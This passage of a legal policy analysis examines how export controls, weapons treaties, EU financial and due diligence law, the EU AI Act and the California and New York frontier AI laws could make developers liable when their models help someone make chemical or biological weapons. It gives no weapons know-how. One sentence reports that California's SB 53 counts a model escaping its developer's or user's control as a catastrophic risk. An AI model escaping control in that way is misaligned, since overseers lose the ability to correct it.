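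Much then depends on the exemption for public information. A model that recites a published method transfers nothing new. But when a model helps a user troubleshoot, it may combine published facts with details of the user's failed experiment, and the resulting advice may never have been published. The exemption therefore protects explanation better than troubleshooting or design, where the developer's legal risk is greater.

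A Dutch dispute suggests how a court might treat such advice. In 2012 the government required Ron Fouchier, a virologist in Rotterdam, to get an export licence before sending a paper on transmissible bird flu to an American journal. Fouchier's institution argued that the work was exempt, but a district court disagreed in 2013, even though the researchers had used established methods. An appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, so the case is not a firm precedent.

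For advice on unlisted items, such as chlorine, coverage again depends on what the company knows. Article 4 can cover unlisted technology, but the duty to notify begins when the exporter is aware of the intended use. It is unclear whether a company is "aware" when an automated classifier flags a conversation and no employee reads it. If it is, a developer that monitors its users takes on duties that a less careful competitor avoids. Due diligence law is meant to remove that advantage by covering what a company should have found.

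American rules have a similar structure. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export control agency, requires licences for technology connected to listed chemical and biological items. The rules reproduced in Chan Robles' *15 C.F.R. Part 730* also restrict Americans anywhere in the world from providing services or support that may contribute to the spread of weapons of mass destruction. This restriction is wider than the EU's basic rule on technical assistance because the service need not involve a listed item, but it generally requires knowledge, which in American export law includes awareness of a high probability.

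### How it applies to an open-weight release

When a European developer publishes a model's weights online, it makes them available to people outside the EU. Publishing them could be an export if the weights were listed technology or software. The weights of an ordinary general-purpose model are not listed, and even if they were, the public-domain exemption would be a strong defence.

The exemption is circular, however, because the weights enter the public domain through the developer's own release. A regulator could therefore argue that the first upload exports something still private. Fouchier's paper raised the same difficulty, since it was written to be published. A licence that forbids users to pass on the weights would weaken the defence further, because the exemption requires unrestricted dissemination.

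The catch-all control in Article 4 is also a poor fit. It has no express exemption for public information, but a developer that releases weights to everybody is not normally aware of any particular weapons use. An authority could inform the developer before the release that the model "may be intended" for weapons, but only if it knew about the release and had some basis for attributing that intention to future users.

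After the release, Article 8 covers almost nothing. The developer gives no further advice, and a person who runs the model at home provides the assistance to themselves. If another company offers the model as an online service, that company sends the answers and is in the same position as the French host. Export law therefore offers the least control over models that a developer can't correct or recall.

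### Attempts to control models directly

Governments have also tried to regulate AI models themselves. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added a US export control on model weights in January 2025. According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025), exporters would need a licence to send a model's weights to any destination if the model had taken more than 10^26 computational operations to train, and officials would presume that each application should be denied. A companion provision extended the control to some models trained abroad on chips made with American technology.

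The rule had large exceptions. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that it concerned closed weights, which the developer keeps private, and that companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could use a licence exception for most destinations. Models with openly available weights were not controlled. The Biden administration had cited weapons of mass destruction among its reasons for the wider framework, but training compute measures the scale of a model's training rather than what information it can provide about pathogens.

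Exporters had 120 days before most of the rule's duties were to take effect, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advanced Compute Resources*. On 13 May 2025, two days before the duties were due to start, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it.

The same administration briefly went further in June 2026. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a Commerce Department letter that ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reports that Anthropic took both models offline and complained that the letter did not specify the national security concerns. The government lifted the order on 30 June, 18 days after issuing it, according to Global Trade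 Alert's *U.S. Administration suspends foreign access to Anthropic’s Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

The episode tested whether using a hosted model is an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that remote access had historically fallen outside American dual-use controls. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the order exceeded the government's powers. Rozenshtein considered the legal authority for the order plausible.

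The main difficulty, according to an essay in the Harvard Law Review, is that a user who can put questions to Mythos has not received its weights. American law treats the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, but the bureau has said that potential access is not release. The government could have treated the model's answers as the release instead, since each one plainly reaches a user, but it would then have had to identify which controlled items they concerned. The essay suggests that the government could also have put the models on the control list. The order was too short-lived to leave much guidance on these questions.

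China's draft controls, published on 16 October 2026, follow the older distinction between moving a model and using it. They would cover 23 AI technologies, including the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reported that the wider revision, which also includes solar power and biomedicine, has 14 prohibited and 26 restricted technologies.

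The draft would restrict a model's core technology if its training took at least 10^26 operations, it had at least two trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), or it ranked among the world's ten most capable models. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026) applies these thresholds to current models. Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0 all exceed two trillion parameters, but the draft exempts technology already public through open-source release or academic papers, so only ERNIE 5.0, which is closed, would be fully restricted. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is in the top ten but would be exempt because its weights are public.

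| Measure | Models covered | People who only use the model online | Open weights | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US rule, January 2025 | Closed models above 10^26 training operations | Not covered | Not covered | Withdrawn in May 2025 |
| US order, June 2026 | Two named Anthropic models | Foreign nationals lost access | Not applicable | Lifted after 18 days |
| Chinese draft, October 2026 | Models above thresholds for compute, size or rank, or trained on important data | Not covered | Exempt once public | Draft; exporters must already register some transfers |

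None of these measures used a model's ability to help with biological or chemical weapons as a criterion. China's commerce ministry cited misuse, but its example was software that writes and alters malicious code. The American rule and the Chinese draft also would not have covered the chatbot in the opening example, because the subscriber only sends questions. The June order would have stopped a foreign subscriber but not an American one, if Anthropic had been able to separate the two.

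### What UN bodies and the OPCW have said

As Punzi notes, the Security Council expressed concern in resolutions in 2016 and 2022 that states and non-state actors might exploit rapid advances in science and technology to spread weapons of mass destruction. Neither resolution added AI to the definition of related materials.

The Council's recent discussions of AI have mostly concerned warfare and terrorism. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reports that the Council met on 11 September 2026 to discuss militants' use of AI, drones and encrypted platforms, and that members had planned a statement after reportedly tense talks over its wording on new technology. Unlike Resolution 1540, such statements do not create binding duties. At another meeting on 24 November, Global Issues reported, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told ambassadors that "killer robots must have no place in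 our future". A ban on killer robots would concern autonomous weapons, not AI models that help people make weapons.

The 1540 Committee has been quieter about AI. Its log of public work in 2025, *What's New?*, has no entry on the subject, but the log consists mostly of document titles, so members may have raised AI in meetings. The comprehensive review in 2027 would be a natural time to clarify whether "technology" includes model weights, although the Committee monitors the resolution and cannot rewrite it.

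Since 2023, a working group of parties to the Biological Weapons Convention has been negotiating ways to strengthen the treaty, including a body to review new science. Such a body could examine AI, but the parties had not agreed on one by the end of 2025. In September 2025, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an "AI verification system". The proposal would use AI to catch violators but did not address companies whose models help them.

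The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, a group of independent experts that advises the director-general, has had a temporary working group on AI since 2025 to study both the risks to the Chemical Weapons Convention and possible uses in inspections. Only the states parties can change the convention or agree on how to interpret it, and they have not adopted a decision that makes an AI developer's unknowing help a form of prohibited assistance.

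### The limits that an Annex entry would import

An entry in the due diligence directive's Annex that simply repeated the ban on assistance would probably carry over the ban's knowledge requirement, as would an entry against "unlawful" assistance. An entry that referred to related materials would bring in the control lists, which may cover the content of an answer but generally not the model. If that entry also followed export law, it would exclude the subscriber in Germany and most published weights.

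The conventions' definition of a weapon would be the strongest addition to due diligence annexes, because it covers even new agents invented by an AI model and doesn't depend on what the developer knew. With that definition, a company would know which harm to look for, but it would not by itself make the company responsible for a customer who causes that harm.

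## Company laws that already name weapons risk, 2019 to 2026

EU financial law already applies definitions from the Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions to companies. Fund managers must disclose investments in firms that make or sell these weapons, and banks must check that they are not moving money for sanctioned weapons programmes. The EU, California and New York have also passed laws on AI models that could help someone make a weapon. Those laws bind the models' developers but do not mention the conventions.

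### Fund managers and "controversial weapons"

The EU's Sustainable Finance Disclosure Regulation, adopted in 2019, requires fund managers, insurers and similar firms to publish information about harm connected with their investments. Detailed rules from 2022 list the indicators they must report, including greenhouse gas emissions and "exposure to controversial weapons". The weapons indicator covers chemical and biological weapons, anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions.

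A fund manager with €100 million invested checks, often through a data company, whether any of its holdings makes or sells one of the four types of weapon. If €2 million is in such firms, it reports 2%. The manager can keep the shares because the regulation requires only disclosure. Managers with more than 500 employees must report, while smaller ones may explain why they don't.

The European Commission's *Commission Notice on the application of the sustainable finance framework* (2025) names the treaties behind the indicator, including both weapons conventions. It explains that the indicator omits nuclear weapons because only three member states have signed the treaty that bans them, and because the older Non-Proliferation Treaty does not prohibit the recognised nuclear powers' programmes.

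The same indicator also appears in a due diligence rule. The EU Taxonomy is a classification of environmentally sustainable activities, and a company must have due diligence procedures to call its activities "aligned" with it. According to the European Commission, those procedures must let the company identify, prevent, mitigate or remedy any exposure to making or selling controversial weapons. EU law has therefore already put the two conventions into corporate due diligence, which weakens any argument that they cannot fit there. But a company can avoid this duty by not claiming alignment, and the duty concerns making or selling weapons, which a chatbot company does not do.

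### The 2025 defence package

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, EU governments wanted more private money for arms makers, but many investors avoided the whole sector. The European Commission projected that defence investment could reach about €800 billion over four years. In a package to encourage that investment, it clarified which weapons its sustainable finance rules single out.

Administrators of stock indices that carry an EU climate label must leave out companies involved in "any activities related to" certain weapons. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/1818* (2025) changed the term for these weapons from "controversial weapons" to "prohibited weapons". The Commission said the old term was confusing and that the treaties do not use it.

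The new definition uses a one-page list of four treaties in the European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Delegated Regulation amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/1818* (2025). The list takes its definition of biological weapons from Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention and its definition of chemical weapons from Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Both definitions include the general purpose criterion, so they cover a new nerve agent without an update to the list.

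Three member states commented on the scope of the definition, and their comments included suggestions to widen it. The Commission declined because it wanted a definition with a firm legal basis, and the relevant treaties either restrict only the use of a weapon or let nuclear states keep their arsenals. It required only that a majority of member states belong to each treaty, while the drafters of the due diligence directive wanted every member state to have ratified. By the Commission's count, 19 of the 27 have ratified the cluster munitions convention, which is enough for the majority test but not the stricter one. The biological and chemical weapons conventions pass both tests.

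The regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 30 December 2025 and gave administrators of existing indices until 30 June 2026 to adapt, according to MLex's *‘Controversial weapons’ clarified as ‘prohibited’ in EU green benchmarks* (2025).

The new definition may soon apply to investment funds too. The European Commission's *Commission welcomes political agreement to simplify transparency rules for sustainable financial products* (2026) reports that Parliament and the Council reached a political agreement on 19 November 2026 to revise the disclosure regulation. Sustainability Online's *EU reaches agreement on new sustainability disclosure rules for financial products* (2026) describes three product categories: sustainable, transition and ESG (environmental, social and governance) basics. At least 70% of a product's investments must match its stated strategy, and every category must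 exclude harmful sectors, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *AB, finansal ürünlerde sürdürülebilirlik kurallarını sadeleştirecek*.

The Council of the European Union's June negotiating position, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), would bar transition funds from investing in activities related to prohibited weapons, as defined in the index rules. It would also drop the requirement for each firm to report adverse impacts across all its investments. If the final text does the same, the manager of a labelled fund will have to avoid weapons makers instead of reporting investments in them, and a manager with no labelled funds will no longer have to publish a weapons figure. The rules will apply two years after publication, according to Haberler's *AB, finansal ürünler için üç sürdürülebilirlik kategorisinde anlaştı* (2026).

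An AI developer that unknowingly helped an attacker through its model would probably not count as a weapons company under any of these rules. The phrase "any activities related to" is broad, but it describes a company's own business, not a stranger's misuse of its product. Even if the rules did exclude the developer, they would affect it only indirectly, by preventing some investors from buying its shares. The European Commission notes that the EU sustainability reporting standard on consumers and end users does not cover unlawful use or misuse of a company's products either.

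### What a bank must check

Banks have a more demanding duty, which concerns what their customers do. It comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and publicly lists countries that fall short. In October 2020 the FATF revised its standards so that countries must require banks and certain other businesses to assess and reduce their risk of proliferation financing.

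The FATF defines that risk narrowly, as the risk that someone breaches, evades or fails to apply the UN asset freezes connected with weapons of mass destruction, which mainly concern North Korea and Iran. A lone attacker's purchase of chemicals with a debit card falls outside the definition, although the bank's separate checks for terrorist financing might detect it.

EU law will go further from July 2027, when a 2024 anti-money-laundering regulation starts to apply. The regulation covers evasion of any EU asset freeze, including freezes on people and organisations involved with chemical weapons. The EU imposes those freezes under a sanctions regime it created in 2018, which also uses the Chemical Weapons Convention's definition of chemical weapons.

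Suppose a trading company asks its bank to finance a shipment of pressure sensors. The bank should already have assessed which of its services, customers and countries expose it most to sanctions evasion, and trade finance usually ranks high. It must verify the company's identity and find out who ultimately owns it. It then checks the company and its owners against the sanctions lists, and for a shipment like this it would also check the buyer and the ship. If a name matches, the bank freezes the money and informs the authorities.

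If no name matches, the bank must still consider whether a listed person is behind the deal. Warning signs include a buyer founded last month, a vague description of the goods, and a shipping route that makes no commercial sense. If the customer can't explain them, the bank holds the payment and reports its suspicion to the national financial intelligence unit, without telling the customer. It generally keeps its records for five years.

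EU sanctions law forbids making money available to a listed person, but it excuses anyone who did not know, and had no reasonable cause to suspect, that they were doing so. The duty to carry out checks has no such excuse, so a bank with poor controls can break the law even if none of its money reaches a weapons programme. Under the new EU rules, the maximum fine for a bank's serious, repeated or systematic breaches must be at least €10 million or 10% of annual turnover. National supervisors will enforce the rules, but from 2028 a new EU authority in Frankfurt will directly supervise some of the riskiest firms.

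These checks show that a law can make a company examine its customers and how they use its services, which the due diligence directive largely does not require. The checks are also hard to do well. The FATF reported in June 2025 that only 16% of the countries assessed had been substantially or highly effective at applying these freezes. Banks also have advantages that a chatbot company lacks, including verified identities, paperwork for each shipment and an official list of names.

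### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computational operations, and the Commission can add other models. Article 55 requires providers of these models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

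Article 55 covers risks from the "use" of a model as well as from its development and release, so the provider must consider what customers do with it. The act's exemptions for open-source models do not apply to models with systemic risk, so a company that publishes such a model's weights must consider misuse too.

A recital of the EU AI Act lists CBRN risks among its examples of systemic risk, including the possibility that a model makes weapons easier to develop or obtain, but the articles on general-purpose models do not mention weapons. The details are in a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign must show the Commission in some other way that it complies with the Act.

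The Code requires signatories to assess CBRN risk for every model with systemic risk. They must consider whether the model could significantly lower the barriers for malicious actors, or significantly increase the harm those actors could do, at any stage from designing a weapon to using it. This test is close to the researchers' idea of uplift, and it does not depend on whether the developer knows of a particular attacker.

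A signatory sets risk levels in advance, usually in terms of what a model can do. It tests the model, estimates the likelihood and severity of harm, and decides with a safety margin whether the risk is acceptable. If it is not, the company must add safeguards, restrict the model or hold it back. It sends its reasoning to the Commission's AI Office before release, and in most cases it must bring in outside evaluators. If it learns that the model may have been involved in someone's death, it has ten days to report this.

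Of the laws in force, this comes closest to requiring providers to prevent AI assistance with weapons. But the duty concerns the model's overall risk, so a single dangerous answer would not by itself prove a breach. The provider also makes the first judgement about what is acceptable, and it has a commercial interest in the result.

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model itself, and order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules intentionally or negligently. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months, so it has had little time to show how strictly it will read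 "acceptable".

### California and New York

California's SB 53 was the first American state law of this kind. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Alston & Bird. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model doing one of three things: giving "expert-level assistance" with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing certain serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control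 of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that anyone could find in substantially similar form outside an AI model. Like the public-domain exemption in export law, this exclusion therefore exempts explanation more than troubleshooting.

The threshold of 50 victims also excludes personal disputes like the one in *Bond v. United States*. But if the subscriber in the chatbot example planned to poison one family, SB 53 would not require the developer to consider that risk, even though the poison would be a chemical weapon under the convention.

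A large developer must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. It must report critical safety incidents to California's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if death is imminent, as Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* summarises. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Liability does not require intent, but a false statement about risk is excused if it was reasonable and made in good faith.

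SB 53 sets no minimum level of safety, so a developer can comply easily by promising little. Its supporters can answer that publishing promises exposes weak ones and makes strong ones legally binding. The legal duty matters because companies such as Anthropic had already adopted thresholds for weapons uplift voluntarily and could have dropped them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that frontier AI should be regulated through published safety frameworks.

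New York's RAISE Act was stricter when legislators passed it in June 2025. It would have forbidden a developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December, she objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed with the legislature to amend it, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

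The amended RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's law and no longer contains the ban on release. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the act adopts the same $500 million revenue threshold. The amendments also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* lists biological weapons development among the harms the act targets.

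New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than California's. It also gave the state's Department of Financial Services power to write further rules, and a new office there will administer the act, according to Davis Polk. The department could therefore make the requirements stricter without another vote in the legislature.

The penalties in both states are small for companies of this size. For a developer with revenue just above $500 million, a $1 million penalty is about 0.2% of a year's revenue, while the maximum fine under the AI Act is at least 3%. Repeated violations would cost more, and a public lawsuit over weapons safeguards could do more damage than the fine.

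According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in the US Congress on 23 July 2026, taking it from a longer draft called the Great American AI Act. The bill is not yet law. In its original form, it would require large developers to undergo independent audits and issue transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

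### The proposed Biotech Act

The European Commission proposed a European Biotech Act on 16 December 2025, mainly to help the biotechnology industry grow, according to Crowell & Moring's *European Commission Proposes Biotech Act to Boost Health Biotechnology in the EU* (2025). The Act would also add biosecurity duties for companies. The proposal, circulated by the Council of the European Union, gives as one reason that national rules on screening products such as the synthetic DNA of dangerous pathogens are inconsistent or absent.

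The duties resemble those of a bank. According to White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*, a company that sells a listed "biotechnology product of concern" would have to verify the customer's identity, assess whether the customer has a "legitimate need", refuse and report suspicious orders, and keep records for three years. Online marketplaces would have the same duties, and laboratories and universities would have similar ones.

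These rules concern the sale of listed products, so they would not make a chatbot company responsible for its model's advice. They could still stop an attacker who follows that advice and tries to order DNA, but not one who uses chlorine. The rules would matter most as a second barrier when the attacker uses a downloaded model.

### The laws compared

The table sets out the main features of each law.

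| Law | What triggers the duty | Who is covered | Standard of care or mental element | Enforcer | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU disclosure regulation, current rules | Investing in firms that make or sell the four types of weapon | Financial firms with over 500 employees; smaller ones may opt out with reasons | Best efforts to obtain data | National financial authorities | Set by national law |
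| EU climate index rules | A company's involvement in activities related to prohibited weapons | Administrators of labelled indices | Must exclude the company | National authorities or the EU markets authority | Depends on the supervisor |
| EU anti-money-laundering regulation, from July 2027 | Risk of breaching or evading asset freezes | Banks and other listed businesses | Checks in proportion to risk | National supervisors; EU authority for some firms | For banks, at least €10 million or 10% of turnover |
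| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A model with systemic risk | The model's provider | Assess and mitigate; fines require intent or negligence | European Commission | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | A model trained with over 10^26 operations | Mainly developers with over $500 million in revenue | Publish a framework and follow it | Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
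| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar to California | Mainly developers with over $500 million in revenue | Similar to California | Attorney General and Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU Biotech Act (proposal) | Sale of a listed product | Sellers, including online marketplaces | Verify the customer and the need; refuse suspicious orders | Not yet in force | Not yet in force |

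### Borrowing a prohibition or naming a harm

The EU's investment rules use a prohibition that states have already agreed on in treaties, while AI laws describe the harm in their own wording and don't cite those treaties.

A rule is easier to defend when it takes its definition from a treaty. If a fund manager asks why chemical weapons count and some other controversial weapon does not, the Commission can point to a treaty that member states have ratified. It used this argument to reject the proposals for a wider definition. A treaty definition also gives companies across the EU the same starting point, and it might prevent courts from striking down fines for vagueness, as the Constitutional Council did with those in the French vigilance law.

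However, a borrowed rule has the same gaps as its source. The investment rules omit nuclear weapons because the treaties do not ban them for everyone. Their legal basis can also shrink: the European Commission notes that five member states have announced plans to leave the treaty on anti-personnel mines. Most importantly for AI, the treaties describe acts such as making and transferring a weapon. That is enough for an investor deciding which companies to avoid, but it does not establish how careful a developer should be with a product that almost everyone uses lawfully.

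A law that names the harm avoids the question of whether "assist" in the Chemical Weapons Convention implies knowledge. The phrases "expert-level assistance" and "significantly lowering the barriers" describe what a model contributes, which a developer can test before release without knowing who might misuse it. Legislators can also include nuclear and radiological weapons, set a minimum scale of harm and exclude public information.

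Nobody yet knows exactly what the new phrases mean. A model can outscore virologists on a written test and still give a novice little help in a laboratory, so two developers could disagree, on the same evidence, about whether their models significantly lower a barrier. The laws also differ in that California's sets a threshold by number of victims, while the EU's Code gives no number.

For AI assistance, naming the harm works better than citing the treaties, because the treaties offer the least guidance on the care a company must take. The conventions could still help with definitions. Under Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention, chlorine that someone releases in a crowded station is clearly a chemical weapon. SB 53 does not define the term, so a court might have to decide whether it covers such a release.

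## What adding weapons treaties to the EU annex would do, 2026 to 2029

Nobody appears to have published a proposal to add the Biological Weapons Convention, the Chemical Weapons Convention or Resolution 1540 to the Annex. The closest suggestions came from arms campaigners, who wanted the laws of war added, and from a Business & Human Rights Resource Centre article, which favoured a longer list of conventions so that companies would consider the many ways technology affects people's rights. This section therefore tests an untried idea against the directive's wording since 18 March 2026.

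### Four ways to change the law

The fastest way to add weapons treaties to the annex is a delegated act, which the European Commission can adopt without a full legislative procedure. The Commission must first consult experts from every member state. Parliament or the Council can then block the act within two months, or within four if either asks for more time.

Both weapons conventions meet the ratification rule for such an act, but they must also fall within something the Annex already covers. The closest match is the right to life, which the Annex takes from Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights.

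Weapons treaties arguably fit in the Annex. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, wrote in General Comment 36 (2018) that Article 6 obliges states to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction, including to non-state actors. ClientEarth's *Sustainability Due Diligence after the Omnibus* (2026) cites the same comment to argue that the Annex still covers climate harm, even though EU legislators deleted the duty to adopt climate plans.

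The argument is strongest for the ban on using chemical weapons, which directly protects life, and weaker for the bans on developing and stockpiling them, which protect life only indirectly. The EU's founding treaties also let delegated acts change only the non-essential parts of a law, and a government could reasonably object that a new class of security risk is essential.

Even a successful delegated act would change little. It would attach a weapons treaty citation to the right to life, but it could not state that unknowing assistance counts, so a company could still argue that "assist" in the Chemical Weapons Convention requires knowledge.

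The Annex's entry on trade in hazardous chemicals looks like another opening, but the Rotterdam Convention behind that entry expressly excludes chemical weapons.

By 26 July 2031, and every five years after that, the Commission must review whether to change the Annex in light of international developments and whether to redefine the chain of activities. It can attach a proposal for new legislation, but the review itself does not change the law. The 2031 deadline falls two years after companies must start to comply.

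Only an amending directive could add a complete weapons entry, because it could change the definitions as well as the list. The Commission would have to propose it, and Parliament and the Council would have to agree. This need not take long, since the 2026 amendment went from proposal to final approval in almost exactly a year, according to the dates in Latham & Watkins' *EU Sustainability Omnibus Published in the Official Journal* (2026). But that amendment narrowed the law, and the same institutions would now have to extend it.

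A member state could also act alone. The 2026 amendment stops states from departing from the directive's rules on identifying, ranking and addressing harm, but it lets them regulate "specific products, services or situations". Recital 38 gives "emerging specific risks" as a reason for this freedom. The recital also rules out national due diligence laws for an entire sector. A state might therefore be able to pass a law on AI models that can help people make biological weapons, but not one on AI companies in general. It would also have to show that its law did not conflict with the EU AI Act.

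It is less clear whether a state could add an entry to its own version of the Annex. Recital 31 of the original directive, in the Council of the European Union's text, let states adopt stricter definitions even if this indirectly widened the duty to identify harm. The 2026 amendment is meant to prevent states from going further than the directive, so it is harder to argue that a state could still add an entry. Only one member state regulates each non-EU company under the directive. This is normally the state where the company has a branch or, if it has none or several, the state where it sells most. A strict French law might therefore not apply to an American developer that Ireland or Germany regulates.

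### Where a weapons entry would go

The Annex has two parts, and neither suits a weapons treaty. Part II covers environmental treaties, and breaching one counts only if the breach harms the environment. If an attacker released chlorine in a railway station, the gas might kill twenty people and disperse within hours, but the deaths would not count under a Part II entry.

Part I covers harm to people only when it results from the abuse of a human right. Adding the Chemical Weapons Convention to its list of human rights instruments would have almost no effect, because the convention imposes prohibitions on states and contains no human rights.

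Some of the harm may already fall under the Annex, most likely under the right to life, whose entry covers more than its example of a badly supervised security guard. However, Bueno, Bernaz and colleagues (2024) warn in *The EU Directive on Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence (CSDDD)* that the word "abuse" suggests a breach of a state's duty under human rights law and could raise the threshold for what counts. A developer would argue that the attacker abused the right to life and that its own failing was, at worst, poor safeguards. But the security guard example also concerns a death caused by someone the company failed to control.

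A second candidate is the ban on measurable environmental degradation, such as air pollution, that harms a person's health or safety. A cloud of toxic gas fits that wording, but the entry's other examples are soil damage, deforestation and excessive water use, so a court would probably hesitate to apply the ban to a terrorist attack.

The entry on biological diversity includes duties under the Cartagena Protocol. These could matter if someone used an AI model to engineer a plant disease that spread from crops to wild species, but they would hardly matter for a disease that affected only people.

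A clean solution would be a new Part III for weapons. A model entry could read:

> The prohibition of making, acquiring, transferring or using a biological or chemical weapon, as defined in Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention and Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The prohibition covers supplying a product or service that materially helps another person do any of these things, whether or not the supplier knows that person's purpose. It does not cover supplying information that is readily available to the public.

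The first sentence borrows the general purpose criterion, so it covers both chlorine and new agents designed by AI. The second removes the need to prove knowledge, and the third follows the exclusion in California's SB 53. A drafter who wanted to include nuclear weapons could add their manufacture by a non-state actor, as Resolution 1540 defines that term.

Under the second sentence, a shop would not break the law merely by innocently selling a chemical to an attacker. An entry in the Annex only describes which harms a company must look for. The company breaks the law if it fails to take appropriate measures against those harms, and a shop selling ordinary cleaning products would have few measures to take.

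Part III would do nothing unless legislators also changed the articles that refer to the Annex.

| Provision | Present wording | Necessary change |
|---|---|---|
| Article 1(1), subject matter | Human rights and environmental impacts | Add weapons impacts |
| Article 3(1), definitions | No weapons category | Define a weapons impact as harm to people or the environment from a breach of Part III |
| Article 3(1)(d), adverse impact | An environmental or human rights impact | Add a weapons impact |
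| Article 3(1)(g), chain of activities | Downstream, only distribution, transport and storage of a product | Add resale of access to AI services, if legislators want to cover resellers |
| Articles 4 and 5, harmonisation and due diligence | "Human rights and environmental due diligence" | Add weapons due diligence |

Legislators could instead pass a shorter amendment that adds a second example under the right to life, covering a death from a biological or chemical weapon that someone made with material help from a company's product or service because the company lacked adequate safeguards. No definitions would have to change. This version would miss weapons that destroy crops or injure people without endangering their lives, but it fits the existing law much better and would probably be easier to pass.

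### Which AI developers are large enough

The directive covers European developers with more than 5,000 employees and worldwide turnover above €1.5 billion, and foreign developers with EU turnover above €1.5 billion. It also covers a parent company if its group as a whole meets the test.

| Company | Test | Approximate figures | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (Alphabet) | EU turnover | More than $100 billion a year from Europe, the Middle East and Africa | Yes |
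| Microsoft | EU turnover | Nearly half of its $282 billion revenue in fiscal 2025 came from outside the United States | Yes |
| OpenAI | EU turnover | About $13 billion worldwide in 2025 | Probably |
| Anthropic | EU turnover | Worldwide sales at an annual rate of about $14 billion in February 2026 | Probably |
| Mistral | Employees and worldwide turnover | Fewer than 1,000 employees and sales at an annual rate of about $400 million in early 2026 | No |

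At those sales levels, OpenAI or Anthropic would cross the threshold if about an eighth of its revenue came from the EU, which accounts for roughly a sixth of the world economy. Both have been growing quickly, so they will probably be covered when the duties begin.

A foreign company must meet the directive's turnover test two years in a row, and the test uses turnover from the year before the last financial year. A check in July 2029 would therefore probably look at sales in 2026 and 2027, and the first of those years has already started.

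The different tests favour European developers. A French AI company with 4,000 employees and €10 billion in turnover would be exempt, while an American one with the same staff and €2 billion in EU sales would not. Recital 30 of the original directive explains that the EU's concept of an employee is hard to apply abroad, but the result is still odd for an industry where small teams can earn a great deal.

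Turnover also doesn't measure what a company's models can do. All of a group's sales count, so Meta would be covered because of its advertising business, but a developer that gives away a very capable model and earns little in Europe would not be.

### Own operations or the customer's use?

The directive does not define "own operations". If the term covers offering a model, a developer may have to prevent the model's misuse. If misuse counts only as the customer's conduct, adding weapons treaties to the annex would have almost no effect on the chatbot example.

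Allison-Hope and Pielemeier (2025), in *The Most Important Piece of Tech Regulation You've Never Heard Of*, make the best case for including harm from private use. They argue that the chain of activities limits only what a company must check about its business partners, and that everything the company does itself, from designing a service to selling it, remains covered. They add that private users are not business partners, so legislators did not exclude harm from private use when they narrowed the chain.

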